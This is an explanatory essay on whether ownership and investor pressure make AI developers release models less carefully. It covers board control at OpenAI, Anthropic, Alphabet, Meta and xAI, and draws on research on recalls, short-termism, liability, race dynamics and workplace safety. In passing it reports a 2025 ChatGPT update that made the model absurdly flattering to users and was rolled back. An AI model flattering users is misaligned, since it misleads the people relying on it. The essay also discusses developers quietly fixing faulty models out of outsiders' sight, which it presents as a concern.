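# Do ownership and investor pressure change how carefully AI developers release their products?

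## Forms of ownership, and how careful shipping is measured

Owning a company mainly means having a say in who sits on its board of directors and a claim on its profits. The board hires the chief executive, who, along with lower-level managers, decides when a product is ready to sell and whether a fault is serious enough to recall it. Scholars of finance, management and health care have long asked whether ownership therefore affects how safe a company's products are. Most of their evidence comes from drugs, cars, medical devices and a few other industries where a careless release can injure or kill.

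The same question now arises for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their ownership changed a good deal during 2026. SpaceX, the rocket company that had absorbed Elon Musk's AI developer xAI in February, raised $75 billion when its shares began trading on 12 June, according to Tech Times' *SpaceX IPO Opens at $135 on Nasdaq* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, followed on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion in what Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026) describes as the largest share offering in history. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, filed confidentially for a listing in June but had not set a date, and said that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company", according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). By July it was considering a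 debut in 2027, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*.

Owners could make a company hasty for two different reasons that people often confuse. They may be impatient for results, or they may not have to pay for the harm a bad product does to others. New owners might be more patient but still not have to pay for that harm.

### Who appoints the board and who receives the profit

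A venture-backed company sells shares privately to funds that specialise in young businesses, most of them not yet profitable. A contract between the founders and the funds divides the board seats, typically giving some to the founders, some to the largest investors, and one or more to outsiders whom both sides accept. The company rarely pays dividends, so the funds make their money when it lists on a stock exchange or a larger company buys it. In a sale, the funds' preferred shares usually entitle them to recover their investment before founders and employees receive anything.

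A listed company has shares that trade on an exchange, and it must publish regular accounts. In the textbook case, thousands of shareholders each own a small stake, and each share carries one vote. The existing board nominates candidates, and the shareholders, many of them pension and index funds, usually elect them unopposed. Shareholders receive profit through dividends, share buybacks, or a higher price when they sell. Because any of them can sell within seconds, managers watch the share price closely even when nobody threatens their jobs. Listing also brings outside scrutiny. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, described it in ABC News' report as the point at which "people are checking your balance sheet, the SEC is governing you". The SEC is the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock-market regulator.

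Founders can raise money from the public and still control the company by dividing its shares into classes with different voting rights. Alphabet, the parent of Google and of its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, does this. Its *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists 5,868 million Class A shares, 835 million Class B shares and 5,527 million Class C shares in July 2026. A Class A share carries one vote, a Class B share ten and a Class C share none. Class B therefore makes up about 7% of the shares (835 million of 12,230 million) and about 59% of the votes (8,350 million of 14,218 million). Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of Class B, and Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) records that both stood for the board again in June. Every share receives the same dividend, so most of the profit goes to other shareholders even though the founders choose the directors.

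This arrangement used to be unusual. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 41% of the companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Among technology companies, 15 out of 31 did.

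In a debt-financed buyout, a private equity fund buys a whole company, largely with borrowed money that the company will have to repay. A company's leverage is the share of its funding that is debt. For example, a fund might pay $100 million for a manufacturer, using $30 million of its own money and $70 million in loans. If it later sells the business for $130 million, it repays the loans and keeps $60 million, twice what it put in (leaving interest aside). If the business is worth only $70 million, the fund has lost its entire $30 million. The fund appoints the board. The lenders receive their interest whether or not the company has a good year, and the fund and its investors take what is left.

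A nonprofit may earn a surplus but may not distribute it. Many American hospitals are nonprofits, with no shareholders and a board that commonly chooses its own successors. Nonprofit control is a looser arrangement, in which a nonprofit appoints the board of a profit-making company while outside investors own shares in that company and profit from them. OpenAI is the prominent case among AI developers. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the operating company and can replace them at any time, yet it held only 26% of the shares when the present structure took effect in October 2025. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains that investors' returns are no longer capped. According to the *November update* from Not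 For Private Gain, a campaign group, the Foundation can also halt the release of a model, which is about as direct a link between an owner's rights and a product launch as any company offers.

The term public benefit corporation (PBC) describes a company's legal form, not who owns it. The directors of a PBC must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The legal form doesn't settle who appoints those directors, and a PBC can be venture-backed, publicly listed, founder-controlled or controlled by a nonprofit. OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both PBCs, but they choose their boards in quite different ways.

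### Who controls the frontier AI developers

The American entries in the table give the position in December 2026. The Chinese entries give the position at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Legal form | Listing | Who holds control |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit | Private; confidential filing in June 2026 | The OpenAI Foundation, which appoints every director |
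| Anthropic | Delaware public benefit corporation | Nasdaq, since November 2026 | A trust that elects most directors; the co-founders, with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters |
| Google DeepMind | Unit of Alphabet, a Delaware corporation | Alphabet: Nasdaq | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, through Class B shares |
| Meta | Delaware corporation | Nasdaq | Mark Zuckerberg, through Class B shares |
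| xAI | Part of SpaceX, a Texas corporation | SpaceX: Nasdaq, since June 2026 | Elon Musk, through Class B shares |
| Alibaba (Qwen models) | Cayman Islands company | New York and Hong Kong | A partnership of senior managers with the right to nominate most directors |
| DeepSeek | Private Chinese company | None | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, whose hedge fund High-Flyer financed it |
| Moonshot AI (Kimi models) | Private Chinese company | None | Its founders and venture investors, Alibaba among them |

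The last column is a simplification. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees with no financial stake, elects a majority of the board, while a single special share gives the seven co-founders their 50.1%. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the same document as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Musk's Class B shares alone elect a majority of SpaceX's board, according to SpaceX's *Form S-1* (2026). Estimates of Zuckerberg's voting power vary slightly with what is counted. *Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes* (Gioino, 2026) gives the higher figure, whereas Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026) attributes 56.1% to a group of his family's holding companies. Both figures are majorities, and in October 2026 those holding companies approved a new corporate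 charter by written consent, so Meta did not need to ask its other shareholders.

Four of the five American developers are listed companies or belong to one, but ordinary public shareholders cannot choose a majority of the board at any of the five. This matters when reading the research on older industries, because much of it compares private companies with listed companies whose shareholders do hold the votes. Public investors cannot dismiss the people in charge of a company like Meta or Anthropic, but they still influence it by setting the price at which it can raise money and the value of the shares it pays its staff with.

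### What careful shipping means

Careful shipping consists of care before release and speed of correction. Care before release is how much a company tests a product and how far it restricts early access. Speed of correction is how fast the company discloses and fixes faults once people are using the product. A company can do well on one and badly on the other. A drug maker might run every trial the regulator requires but then withhold reports of side effects for a year, while a software company might release a half-tested product and fix it by the next morning. Fast correction is valuable when early failures are small and reversible, but has little value when the first failure is fatal.

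For an AI model, care before release shows up in several practices:

- the time a developer spends on testing between the end of training and the launch
- the test results it publishes, usually in a "system card", a document that describes a new model's dangerous capabilities and misbehaviour
- the access it gives to outside testers, such as government institutes or independent laboratories, before the launch
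- restricted release, in which only some users get the model, or the public gets a weaker version to begin with

In an early example of restricted release, OpenAI published its GPT-2 text generator in stages in 2019, starting with the smallest version in February and ending with the full one in November.

Each of these is an imperfect sign of care. Outsiders seldom know when training ended, and a long gap before launch may mean thorough tests or just a busy release schedule. Developers choose which results to publish. Outside testers may get two months with a model or only two days. A company short of computing power will restrict access whether or not it is worried about safety, and may well give safety as the reason.

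The closest equivalent to a recall is a rollback, in which the developer withdraws a released model or update and restores an earlier version. In April 2025, OpenAI took only days to roll back an update that had made ChatGPT absurdly flattering. Rollback works because most people use such models on the developer's own servers. It does not work for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Meta have all released models this way. The developer can publish a better version but cannot withdraw copies people have already downloaded, so nearly all the care has to come before release.

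A developer that runs its own servers may also be tempted to correct faults without telling anybody. Users then get a safer product, but outsiders cannot tell that the faults ever existed. Car makers have faced the same issue, which recall law already addresses.

### How a recall starts

A recall is the withdrawal or correction of a product already sold. The correction can be a new label, a part that a technician fits, or a software update, so the product need not go back to the factory. In the United States the manufacturer nearly always starts the recall itself, though the rules differ by industry.

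The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed Food and Drug Administration (FDA) records for fiscal years 2020 to 2024 in *Medical Device Recalls* (2025). Manufacturers recalled 3,934 devices in that period, all voluntarily. The manufacturer found the problem itself in 3,788 cases (96%). In 145 cases the FDA found it and the manufacturer then acted, and in one case the FDA formally asked for a recall. The FDA has had the power to order recalls since 1990 and has used it four times, most recently in 1992. Before it can require a recall, it must find a reasonable probability of serious harm or death, order the company to stop distribution and warn users, and offer a hearing. A manufacturer that acts on its own to reduce a health risk must report to the FDA within 10 working days of starting.

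That deadline runs from the start of the recall, so it does not push a company to begin one sooner. GAO describes a warming blanket for hypothermia patients that overheated and burned people's skin. The manufacturer had not reported the burns, although the law required it to, and an FDA investigator discovered them during a site inspection in 2023. The agency sent a warning letter in March 2024, and the recall began that December. In another case, the FDA asked a company in November 2022 to withdraw diagnostic devices that the agency had never approved, and the company began its recall the following August, after a second letter. Companies can also act quickly. In 2022, the maker of a faulty silicone breathing tube sent its customers a safety notice two days after the FDA had written to health care providers about the problem.

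Drug recalls also usually begin with the manufacturer. The FDA can request a recall, but it has no general power to order one for an ordinary medicine. If a company refuses, the agency can warn the public, ask a court to seize the stock, or move to withdraw its approval of the drug. Makers of approved drugs must report certain quality problems, such as contamination, within three working days.

For cars, the authority is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). A manufacturer that decides a vehicle has a safety defect must notify the agency within five working days, then notify owners and repair the defect for free. NHTSA can also investigate on its own initiative and then order a recall, although manufacturers usually recall vehicles before it does so.

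Software updates have made these rules harder to apply. *What Is (and Isn't) a Product Recall?* (Astvansh, Antia and Tellis, 2024) describes the case of Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system. In August 2021, NHTSA opened an investigation into 12 crashes. Tesla then changed the Autopilot software over the internet without informing the agency or the affected owners. NHTSA wrote back that the law requires a manufacturer to initiate a recall by notifying the agency, however it delivers the repair. Musk, who runs Tesla, has called the word "recall" in such cases "anachronistic and just flat wrong". He has a point about the word, since owners don't return their cars, but the agency needs the notice because without it nobody outside the company can tell how often the product fails. An AI developer that quietly replaces a faulty model on its servers is doing much the same as Tesla did, without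 a comparable regulator to answer to.

### Why a recall count misleads

Researchers often compare companies' safety by counting recalls, because regulators publish them, but a company can have fewer recalls because it leaves more defective products on the market. Suppose firm A sells 10 defective products and recalls 8, while firm B sells 20 and recalls 6. B has fewer recalls, although it sold twice as many defective products and left 14 of them in people's hands, compared with A's 2.

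The number of recalls is the product of two things, the number of defects and the share of them that the company finds and acts on:

recalls = defects × share corrected

Expected recalls are the number of defects multiplied by the share corrected, which gives 10 × 0.8 = 8 for firm A and 20 × 0.3 = 6 for firm B. A low count can mean few defects or a low share corrected, and a researcher cannot tell which from the count alone. This problem is worse in a study of ownership, because investor pressure could plausibly affect both the number of defects and the share corrected. Suppose impatient investors push firm A to cut its testing, so that its defects rise from 10 to 12, and also make its managers reluctant to announce bad news, so that the share corrected falls from 80% to 60%. Expected recalls fall from 8 to about 7, but the defects that remain in use rise from 2 to nearly 5. A researcher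 with only the recall data would wrongly conclude that investor pressure had made the firm slightly safer.

A count also gives every recall the same weight. The FDA sorts device recalls into three classes by the danger to patients. GAO's examples range from heart pumps whose catheters pierced the wall of the left ventricle, in the most serious class, to breathing circuits with the date of manufacture printed where the expiry date should have been, in the least serious. A count also misses some serious cases because they were not called recalls. Astvansh and colleagues point out that after the Boeing 737 Max crashes, Boeing issued a "service bulletin" and the Federal Aviation Administration a "directive", so a search for recalls would miss both. The researchers reviewed several hundred studies and reports, along with ten sets of recall data from five countries and regions, and argue that gaps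 in the law have biased the findings of research on recalls.

Delay before recall measures how quickly a company acts once it has reason to. The warming-blanket case would score badly on this measure and the breathing-tube case well, although each counts as one recall. Outsiders rarely know when a company first understood that it had a problem, so researchers tend to measure from the first complaint or accident report in a public database. The average delay also covers only the faults that the company eventually recalled. If firm B made its 6 recalls within a week and firm A took three months over its 8, B would look much prompter, because the average would leave out the 14 faults that B never corrected.

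Injuries come closest to what people care about, but they depend on how many customers a company has as well as on how careful it is. If each fault left in use injures one customer in 100,000 every year, and A has a million customers and B has 100,000, then A's 2 remaining faults injure 20 people a year and B's 14 injure 14. A injures more people, even though each of B's customers faces seven times the risk. Researchers therefore need honest reports and injury rates per user, mile or patient. The FDA receives 2 to 4 million reports of device problems a year, many of them from manufacturers, but the maker of the warming blanket had reported none of the burns it caused.

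Almost no comparable figures exist for AI. No American agency publishes a list of corrected models like the FDA's list of recalled devices, and when a chatbot gives someone bad medical advice, often no record connects the harm to a particular version of the model.

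## The argument that investor pressure makes companies careless

The argument that investor pressure makes companies careless rests on four premises:

1. Testing a product costs money and delays its release, and the company bears both costs now.
2. Investors can't easily see the benefit, which consists mostly of accidents that never happen.
3. Boards and investors reward managers for the results that investors can see.
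4. Nothing else, such as lawsuits or the loss of customers' trust, makes managers take enough care.

Nobody disputes that testing is expensive, but the argument's other premises are all open to challenge, and it fails if any one of them is false. For example, if investors could see how well a company tests its products, careful testing would raise the share price and managers would have no reason to skimp on it.

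### Why managers inflate earnings when nobody is fooled

Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed why managers might sacrifice the future to improve this year's figures, even though they seem to gain nothing by it. Professional investors know that managers flatter their results, and they allow for it.

In his model, a company's earnings have a lasting part and a part due to luck. Nobody can observe them separately, so investors use this year's earnings to forecast later ones. Managers can raise this year's earnings by "borrowing" from next year's, for instance by cancelling work that would have raised later earnings. The company loses more next year than the extra earnings are worth today, but investors can't see the borrowing.

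If investors believed that no manager borrowed from future earnings, a manager who did so would appear to run a better company, and its share price would rise. Managers therefore borrow, and investors learn to subtract the usual amount from every company's reported earnings. If a manager then stopped borrowing, the company would report lower earnings, and investors would undervalue it because they would still subtract the usual amount. So managers keep borrowing even though investors are not fooled. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who each do what is best for themselves both end up worse off.

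How much managers borrow depends on the share of their stock that they expect to sell soon (π), the weight that investors give to current earnings when they forecast later ones (α), and the interest rate (r). They stop when one more dollar today would cost the company, next year,

(1 + r) / (1 − π) × (1 + πα / r)

dollars. At an interest rate of 10%, managers who never sell (π = 0) will give up at most $1.10 next year for a dollar today, which is also what is best for the company. If they expect to sell a tenth of their stock and α is 0.5, they will give up as much as $1.83. A high π can also represent other pressures, such as the threat of a takeover or the need to issue new shares.

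Stein's examples of spending that investors can't see include extra attention to clients and low prices that attract future customers. He doesn't discuss product safety, but testing fits his description well. When a company tests for three more months, outsiders see higher costs and later sales, but they can't easily tell whether the company is being careful or is just slow.

### Doubts about short-termism

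Stein was answering the economist Michael Jensen, who thought managers would be short-sighted only if they cared too little about the share price. Jensen believed that investors see through inflated earnings, so a manager who harms the company's long-run prospects lowers its share price today. In his view, managers are short-sighted when they own little stock, when their pay depends on accounting profits, or when they misunderstand what investors value.

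Investors also don't need to hold a share for long to care about the company's future. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* explains that a trader who plans to sell next month still gains from an investment that will pay off in ten years, as long as other investors hear of it and the price rises. The paper allows that frequent trading could do harm in other ways. For example, if trades unrelated to a company's prospects make its share price swing, the company may have to pay more to raise money.

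Jensen also had evidence from John McConnell and Chris Muscarella, who had found in 1985 that share prices rose when companies announced higher investment, except in the oil industry. Investors were also paying high prices for start-ups, such as the biotechnology company Genentech, that spent heavily and had yet to make a profit.

Stein replied that if short-sighted managers approve only the most profitable projects, any project they announce is unusually good news, so the share price should rise even though they invest too little. He added that start-ups' current earnings reveal little about their future, so α is low and managers gain less from inflating those earnings. He quoted a joke among analysts of high-tech start-ups that they don't worry about current earnings until they turn positive. In the example above, managers would give up at most $1.34 instead of $1.83 if α were 0.1 instead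 of 0.5.

The sceptics are convincing about projects that investors can see, such as a new factory or a drug that has entered trials, but less so about the thoroughness of tests that outsiders never hear about. Stein concedes that the theory is hard to check from company accounts, because they don't separately show the spending most at risk.

An AI developer whose value depends on models it has not yet built might face much less pressure to report high earnings. But its investors may watch another measure, such as revenue growth, and its managers could inflate that instead. Aghion and Stein (2008) study companies that must choose between growth and profit margins, and suggest that investors shift their emphasis between the two over time.

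### Rewarding what can be measured

Even a company with no outside investors can neglect safety because of how it pays its managers. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered an employee who has several tasks and limited attention. A bonus for one task makes the employee work harder at it, but also draws attention away from the others. Factory workers paid for each item they make may produce more items of worse quality, or wear out the machines. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

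The employer can only reward the tasks it can measure. The harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the bonus should be for any other task that competes with it for attention. Sometimes the employer should pay a fixed wage, even if it can measure part of the work perfectly. The model assumes that people will do some work without a bonus, and a fixed wage gives them no financial reason to neglect the part that nobody measures.

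A product's release date and revenue are easy to measure, but the quality of its testing is not. A chief executive with a large bonus for revenue will therefore tend to neglect testing, even if a patient founder owns the company and wants it done. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one person, with strong incentives, and the rest to another, with weak ones. A company could follow this advice by having somebody on a fixed salary decide whether a product is safe to release. Any owner could do that, though one who wants fast growth may not want to.

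### Impatient managers and harm the company does not pay for

An example shows how the two causes of haste differ. Suppose a company can release a product now or spend a few more months testing it. Waiting would cost the company $50 million. Releasing now carries a 2% chance of serious harm, which the tests would prevent.

If the harm would cost the company 4,000 in compensation, repairs and lost customers, the expected cost of early release is 2% of 4,000, or 80. A patient owner waits, because 80 is more than the 50 gained by releasing early. A manager who expects to have left before any trouble appears might count later losses at only half their value. The expected cost then looks like 40, so the manager releases the product, a case of short-termism that is bad for the company itself.

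Now suppose the harm to the public would be 10,000, and the company would have to pay only 1,000 of it. The expected cost to the company of releasing early is 20, which is less than the cost of waiting, so even a patient owner releases early. The expected harm to the public is 200, four times the cost of waiting. This is an externality, and lengthening the owner's horizon would not change the decision, because releasing early is already best for the company.

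Shares that managers can't sell for ten years might cure short-termism, but it takes liability to make the company pay for harm to strangers. An article published by the Cato Institute sets out the standard theory, in which damages equal to the harm lead a company to treat that harm as its own cost. In the example, a patient owner waits once the company must pay more than 2,500, since a 2% chance of paying 2,500 is an expected loss of 50. The impatient manager waits only above 5,000. Both would wait under full liability of 10,000, but only if the company could pay it. Owners of a company worth 2,000 can lose no more than 2,000, so their expected loss is 40 and they would still release early.

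Ownership could also matter if a founder or a nonprofit board cared about the public's losses in themselves. They would then count the full 200 and wait, whatever the law required.

### Do share prices, lawsuits and reputation make companies careful?

If companies lose enough when their products turn out to be unsafe, they have good reason to be careful even without regulation. *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (Jarrell and Peltzman, 1985) tried to measure those losses for drugs and cars. It used an event study, which compares a share's return around an announcement with its normal return and treats the difference as investors' estimate of what the news will cost the company.

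Jarrell and Peltzman's car sample contained 116 major recalls by the three largest American manufacturers between 1967 and 1981. From the day before a recall to the day after, the manufacturer's shares returned 0.81% less than normal. Marcus and Bromiley (1988), in *The Rationale for Regulation*, put the total loss that Jarrell and Peltzman found at nearly seven times the direct cost of the recall. Shareholders of companies that recalled drugs also lost far more than the direct cost. The extra loss presumably reflects damage to the company's reputation and the lawsuits that investors expect.

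Marcus and Bromiley then repeated the car study with 119 recalls from four periods between 1967 and 1983. They found a similar initial fall of 0.72% over two days, but the shares recovered about a week later. By the eighth trading day the cumulative loss was 0.16%, too small to distinguish from ordinary fluctuation. Only Chrysler, which came close to bankruptcy during those years, had a statistically significant average loss. Jarrell and Peltzman had not examined the sixth day, when most of the recovery occurred. Marcus and Bromiley could not say whether the recovery was more than chance, or fully explain why their results differed from Jarrell and Peltzman's.

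*The Deterrent to Dubious Corporate Behavior* (Bromiley and Marcus, 1989) examined only 91 recalls that the *Wall Street Journal* had not hinted at in the preceding year. The companies' shares again fell (by 0.64%) and then recovered. In about 40% of cases, the shares did better than normal around the announcement, so a manager who followed recalls one at a time would hardly have noticed a penalty.

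The same paper calculates whether Ford profited from selling the Pinto, a small car with a dangerous fuel tank. Ford had rushed the car to market in 38 months instead of the usual 43. In 1981 dollars, the company saved between $16.5 million and $34.5 million by not fixing the tank in 1.5 million cars, and the early launch added between $12.4 million and $20.1 million in profit. Lawsuits cost an estimated $23.6 million to $33.6 million. Without a recall, Ford would have gained $5.3 million to $21 million overall, even though federal investigators had counted 27 deaths and 24 serious injuries.

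The threat of a recall could reverse that result. Bromiley and Marcus put the direct cost of recalling the cars, including lost sales, at $33.8 million to $150.8 million, so selling them would stop being profitable if the chance of a recall exceeded about 15%. If the cost were instead the typical two-day fall in the share price, the threshold would be between 20% and 79%. These figures are rough reconstructions. But between 1981 and 1987, only 7 of NHTSA's 29 recall requests to American manufacturers led to any recall.

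The evidence from other products is also mixed. Thirumalai and Sinha (2011), in *Product Recalls in the Medical Device Industry*, studied device makers from 2002 to 2005 and found that recalls caused no significant loss to shareholders on average, though they had expected losses large enough to deter dangerous products. Companies that had already recalled devices were less likely to do so again, which the researchers attribute to learning. However, a preliminary draft by Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2013), *Product Recalls, Resource Reallocation, and Contagion along the Supply Chain*, reports that 816 recalls of cars, drugs, devices, food and other goods cost shareholders an average of 1.72% over eleven trading days, or about $286 million. Their sample includes only recalls that the press covered, so it may leave out many that investors ignored.

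Even large shareholder losses would not settle whether companies take enough care. Jarrell and Peltzman's ratio compares those losses with the direct cost of a recall, but the relevant comparison is with the harm to the public. In the example above, if a recall costs 150 directly and shareholders lose 1,000, their loss is nearly seven times the direct cost but only a tenth of the harm.

Share prices fall when a company announces a recall, not when it sells the defective product. The prospect of a loss gives managers a reason to test more before release, but also to keep quiet about any fault found later. *Short Termism, Bad News Disclosure, and Public Health* examines whether drug makers under short-term pressure delay recalls. Investors can also discourage managers from abandoning a product before it goes on sale. Ahmed, Gardella and Nanda (2002), in *Wealth Effect of Drug Withdrawals on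 Firms and Their Competitors*, found that shareholders lost more when a company gave up on a drug in advanced trials than when it withdrew one already on the market. Investors may be right to react that way, because an unreleased drug has all of its sales ahead of it, but managers who watch the share price will find it harder to abandon the drug.

Lawsuits affect how companies behave, but they don't always make products safer. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, found that after liability suits over medical devices, both the companies sued and others introduced fewer new products. The American Marketing Association's *The Boeing Lesson* (2024) describes research finding that companies were less likely to recall products when covered by laws that make it harder for shareholders to sue managers. The researchers attribute this to managers wanting to avoid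 the immediate costs. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) doubt that product liability adds much to the safety of many widely sold products, partly because regulation and the fear of losing customers already make their manufacturers careful. If they are right, the premise that nothing else corrects managers is too strong for those products.

*Product Recalls and Firm Reputation* (Jovanovic, 2020) estimates how much concern for reputation can do to make companies careful, using a model fitted to 48,000 records of car recalls from 1978 to 2007. In the model, customers can't see how much effort a company puts into quality, so they judge it by the time since its last recall. A company that has gone longer without a recall can charge more, so it has more to lose and takes more care. Jovanovic estimates that reputation accounted for 8.3% of companies' value, and that a heavy tax on recalls, offset by a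 subsidy, would cut the annual recall rate from about 15% to under 2%. These figures depend on assumptions about demand and the cost of effort, and the model doesn't allow for companies hiding defects. Companies in the model take too little care even though they fully compensate their customers, because customers can't see the effort and so can't pay for it directly.

### Competition as a rival explanation

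A company may also release a product too early because a rival might get there first. The patient owner who would bear the full 4,000 preferred to wait because waiting cost 50, while early release had an expected cost of 80. If waiting also carried a 10% chance of losing business worth 400 to a rival, it would cost 90, and the owner would release early. This race pressure can cause early release even when investors are patient and the company compensates everyone it harms.

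Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a well-known model of such a race, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it. In the model, several companies compete to build a powerful AI system. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Safety slows a company down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner avoids disaster with a probability equal to its level of safety. A company receives 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures how much the company minds losing.

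Suppose two companies know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If e is 1, a company that loses is no better off than in a disaster, so the laggard will give up all safety trying to win. The leader can then keep a safety level of only 0.2 without losing its lead, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If e is 0.5, the laggard has less to gain from cutting safety, the leader can keep a level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

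In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a simplified race game chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three AI developers and attributes most of their haste to the contest between them. However, Gan sets the strength of that contest to account for whatever haste is not explained by impatience or by harm the developers don't pay for.

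Owners may still matter in a race, because they can influence how much a company minds losing. Investors who profit only if their own company wins will mind more than a nonprofit that would be content for somebody else to build the system safely. If competition alone explained haste, companies facing the same rivals from the same position should be about equally careful, whoever owned them. Comparing companies with different owners in the same industry is therefore a better test of the investor argument than observing that one company sped up after raising money, since its rivals may have sped up too.

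## Stock market listing and safety

Researchers studying companies with different owners in the same industry have often compared listed companies with private ones. Listing simultaneously changes how much a company must disclose, how easily its owners can sell, and how many owners it has. Thousands of owners who don't know the business usually replace a few who do.

Pressure to reach quarterly earnings targets often follows a stock market listing, but it isn't part of listing itself. The other changes associated with listing don't always happen together either. A private company that has sold bonds to the public may have to file accounts even though its shares aren't traded on an exchange. Anthropic's first sale of shares on an exchange brought disclosure and a daily share price, but didn't give outside shareholders control of the board.

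Listing might make a company safer. Journalists and regulators watch listed companies more closely, and an accident can do more damage to a well-known company's reputation. Listed companies can also raise money more easily, so they have less need to cut spending on safety when cash is short.

Managers of a listed company know far more about its safety than its shareholders. Shareholders see the profit but not the skipped maintenance, much as investors in Stein's model can't see managers raising current earnings at the expense of future ones. Most shareholders also own shares in many companies, so they lose little from an accident at one of them. A private owner who lives near a mine and has most of their wealth in it has more to lose.

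### Injuries at listed and private companies

*Does Sunlight Kill Germs?* (Liang, Qi and colleagues, 2022) combined company accounts with injury records from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates most American workplaces. Adjusted for hours worked, the average injury rate was 8.39 at workplaces owned by listed companies and 9.10 at those owned by private companies. Per 100 employees, the figures were 7.9 and 8.4 injuries a year. The gap was slightly narrower for injuries that kept people off work or forced them to change duties.

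The raw gap of about 8% is weak evidence, because listed companies differ from private ones in size and industry. The researchers estimated how likely each workplace was to belong to a listed company from its industry, state and number of employees, and from its parent company's size, debt and cash. They then paired listed and private workplaces with similar probabilities. The two groups no longer differed significantly on any of ten characteristics, but the listed companies still had fewer injuries.

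In the full sample of about 194,000 yearly records, the injury gap between private and listed workplaces was 1.35 after allowing for industry, state, year and workplace size. The gap widened to 1.83 when the same workplace was compared under listed and private ownership, so permanent differences between workplaces can't explain it. A further correction, made because companies choose whether to list, gave a gap of 5.68. That would imply that listing prevents more than half of all injuries, which is hard to believe. The gap had the same direction in all three estimates, but its size varied widely.

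Listed companies might also be safer because they hire different people. Their job advertisements asked for cognitive skills twice as often as those of private companies, and founders ran 3% of listed companies, compared with 8% of private ones. The gap was still about 1 or more when the researchers adjusted for either difference.

To test whether outside scrutiny was responsible, Liang and colleagues studied places where a local newspaper had closed. One factory's safety record is unlikely to decide whether a newspaper survives, so they could use closures to see what happens when scrutiny falls for unrelated reasons. After the closures, injuries rose more at listed companies than at private ones. They also found that the press paid more attention to safety problems at listed companies, and that regulators were more likely to inspect those companies outside the routine schedule and imposed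 larger penalties for the violations they found.

One weakness is that OSHA's injury figures come from logs that employers keep. A company that fears bad publicity has a reason to prevent injuries, but also a reason not to record them. The newspaper test can't separate these two effects, because a company that no longer fears the local press has less reason to prevent injuries and less reason to leave them out of its logs.

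### Coal mines that passed to listed owners

Gilje and Wittry (2021), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, found that safety worsened in American coal mines when they came under the ownership of listed companies. This happened when a mine's parent company went public or a listed company bought the mine. Their sample contains 4,257 mines and 1,411 owners, 68 of which were listed at some point. They compared each mine with itself under different owners, which holds constant the type of coal, the mining method and the natural ventilation.

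Federal inspectors must visit every underground mine at least four times a year and every surface mine at least twice. They grade each violation by how likely it is to cause an accident. Under listed owners, violations that inspectors thought unlikely to cause an accident rose by 57%, while more dangerous violations did not change significantly. The total also did not change significantly once the researchers allowed for output, hours and other differences. Gilje and Wittry conclude that listed owners accepted more small risks but were not reckless.

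Deaths still rose, by an estimated 0.097 per mine each year under a listed owner, compared with an average of 0.022 deaths across the whole sample. The size of that estimate is doubtful because listed companies owned the mines in 22% of the yearly records. Even if every death had happened under a listed owner, the average rate there would have been only 0.10 (0.022 divided by 0.22). Deaths are also rare enough that a few accidents could change the result substantially.

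Mines also produced 13% more coal per hour of work under listed owners. The increase in violations occurred only in the third of mines whose productivity grew most over their lifetimes, and in those mines low-probability violations more than doubled. This suggests that mines produced some of the extra coal by doing less for safety, for instance by spending less time on maintenance.

Gilje and Wittry also estimate shareholders' net gain. The extra coal was worth about $3.19 million a year to an average mine. When a miner died, the owner's shares lost an average of 1.41% over eleven trading days, or about $31.6 million. An extra 0.097 deaths a year would therefore cost shareholders $3.06 million, almost as much as the coal was worth. But if the true increase in deaths was half as large, shareholders had a net gain of about $1.7 million a year per mine. Running the mines harder would then have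 benefited the company while harming the miners, which is an externality rather than short-termism.

Other results fit the idea that shareholders can't see what managers are doing. When coal prices fall, profits fall even at well-run mines, so distant shareholders struggle to tell whether the manager is to blame. Managers then have the most reason to push up output. The researchers found that violations and productivity rose under listed owners only in years when coal prices were falling. They also found the effect only at mines within about 105 miles of the owner's headquarters, perhaps because private owners had been taking extra care close to home.

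### Bonuses in place of oversight

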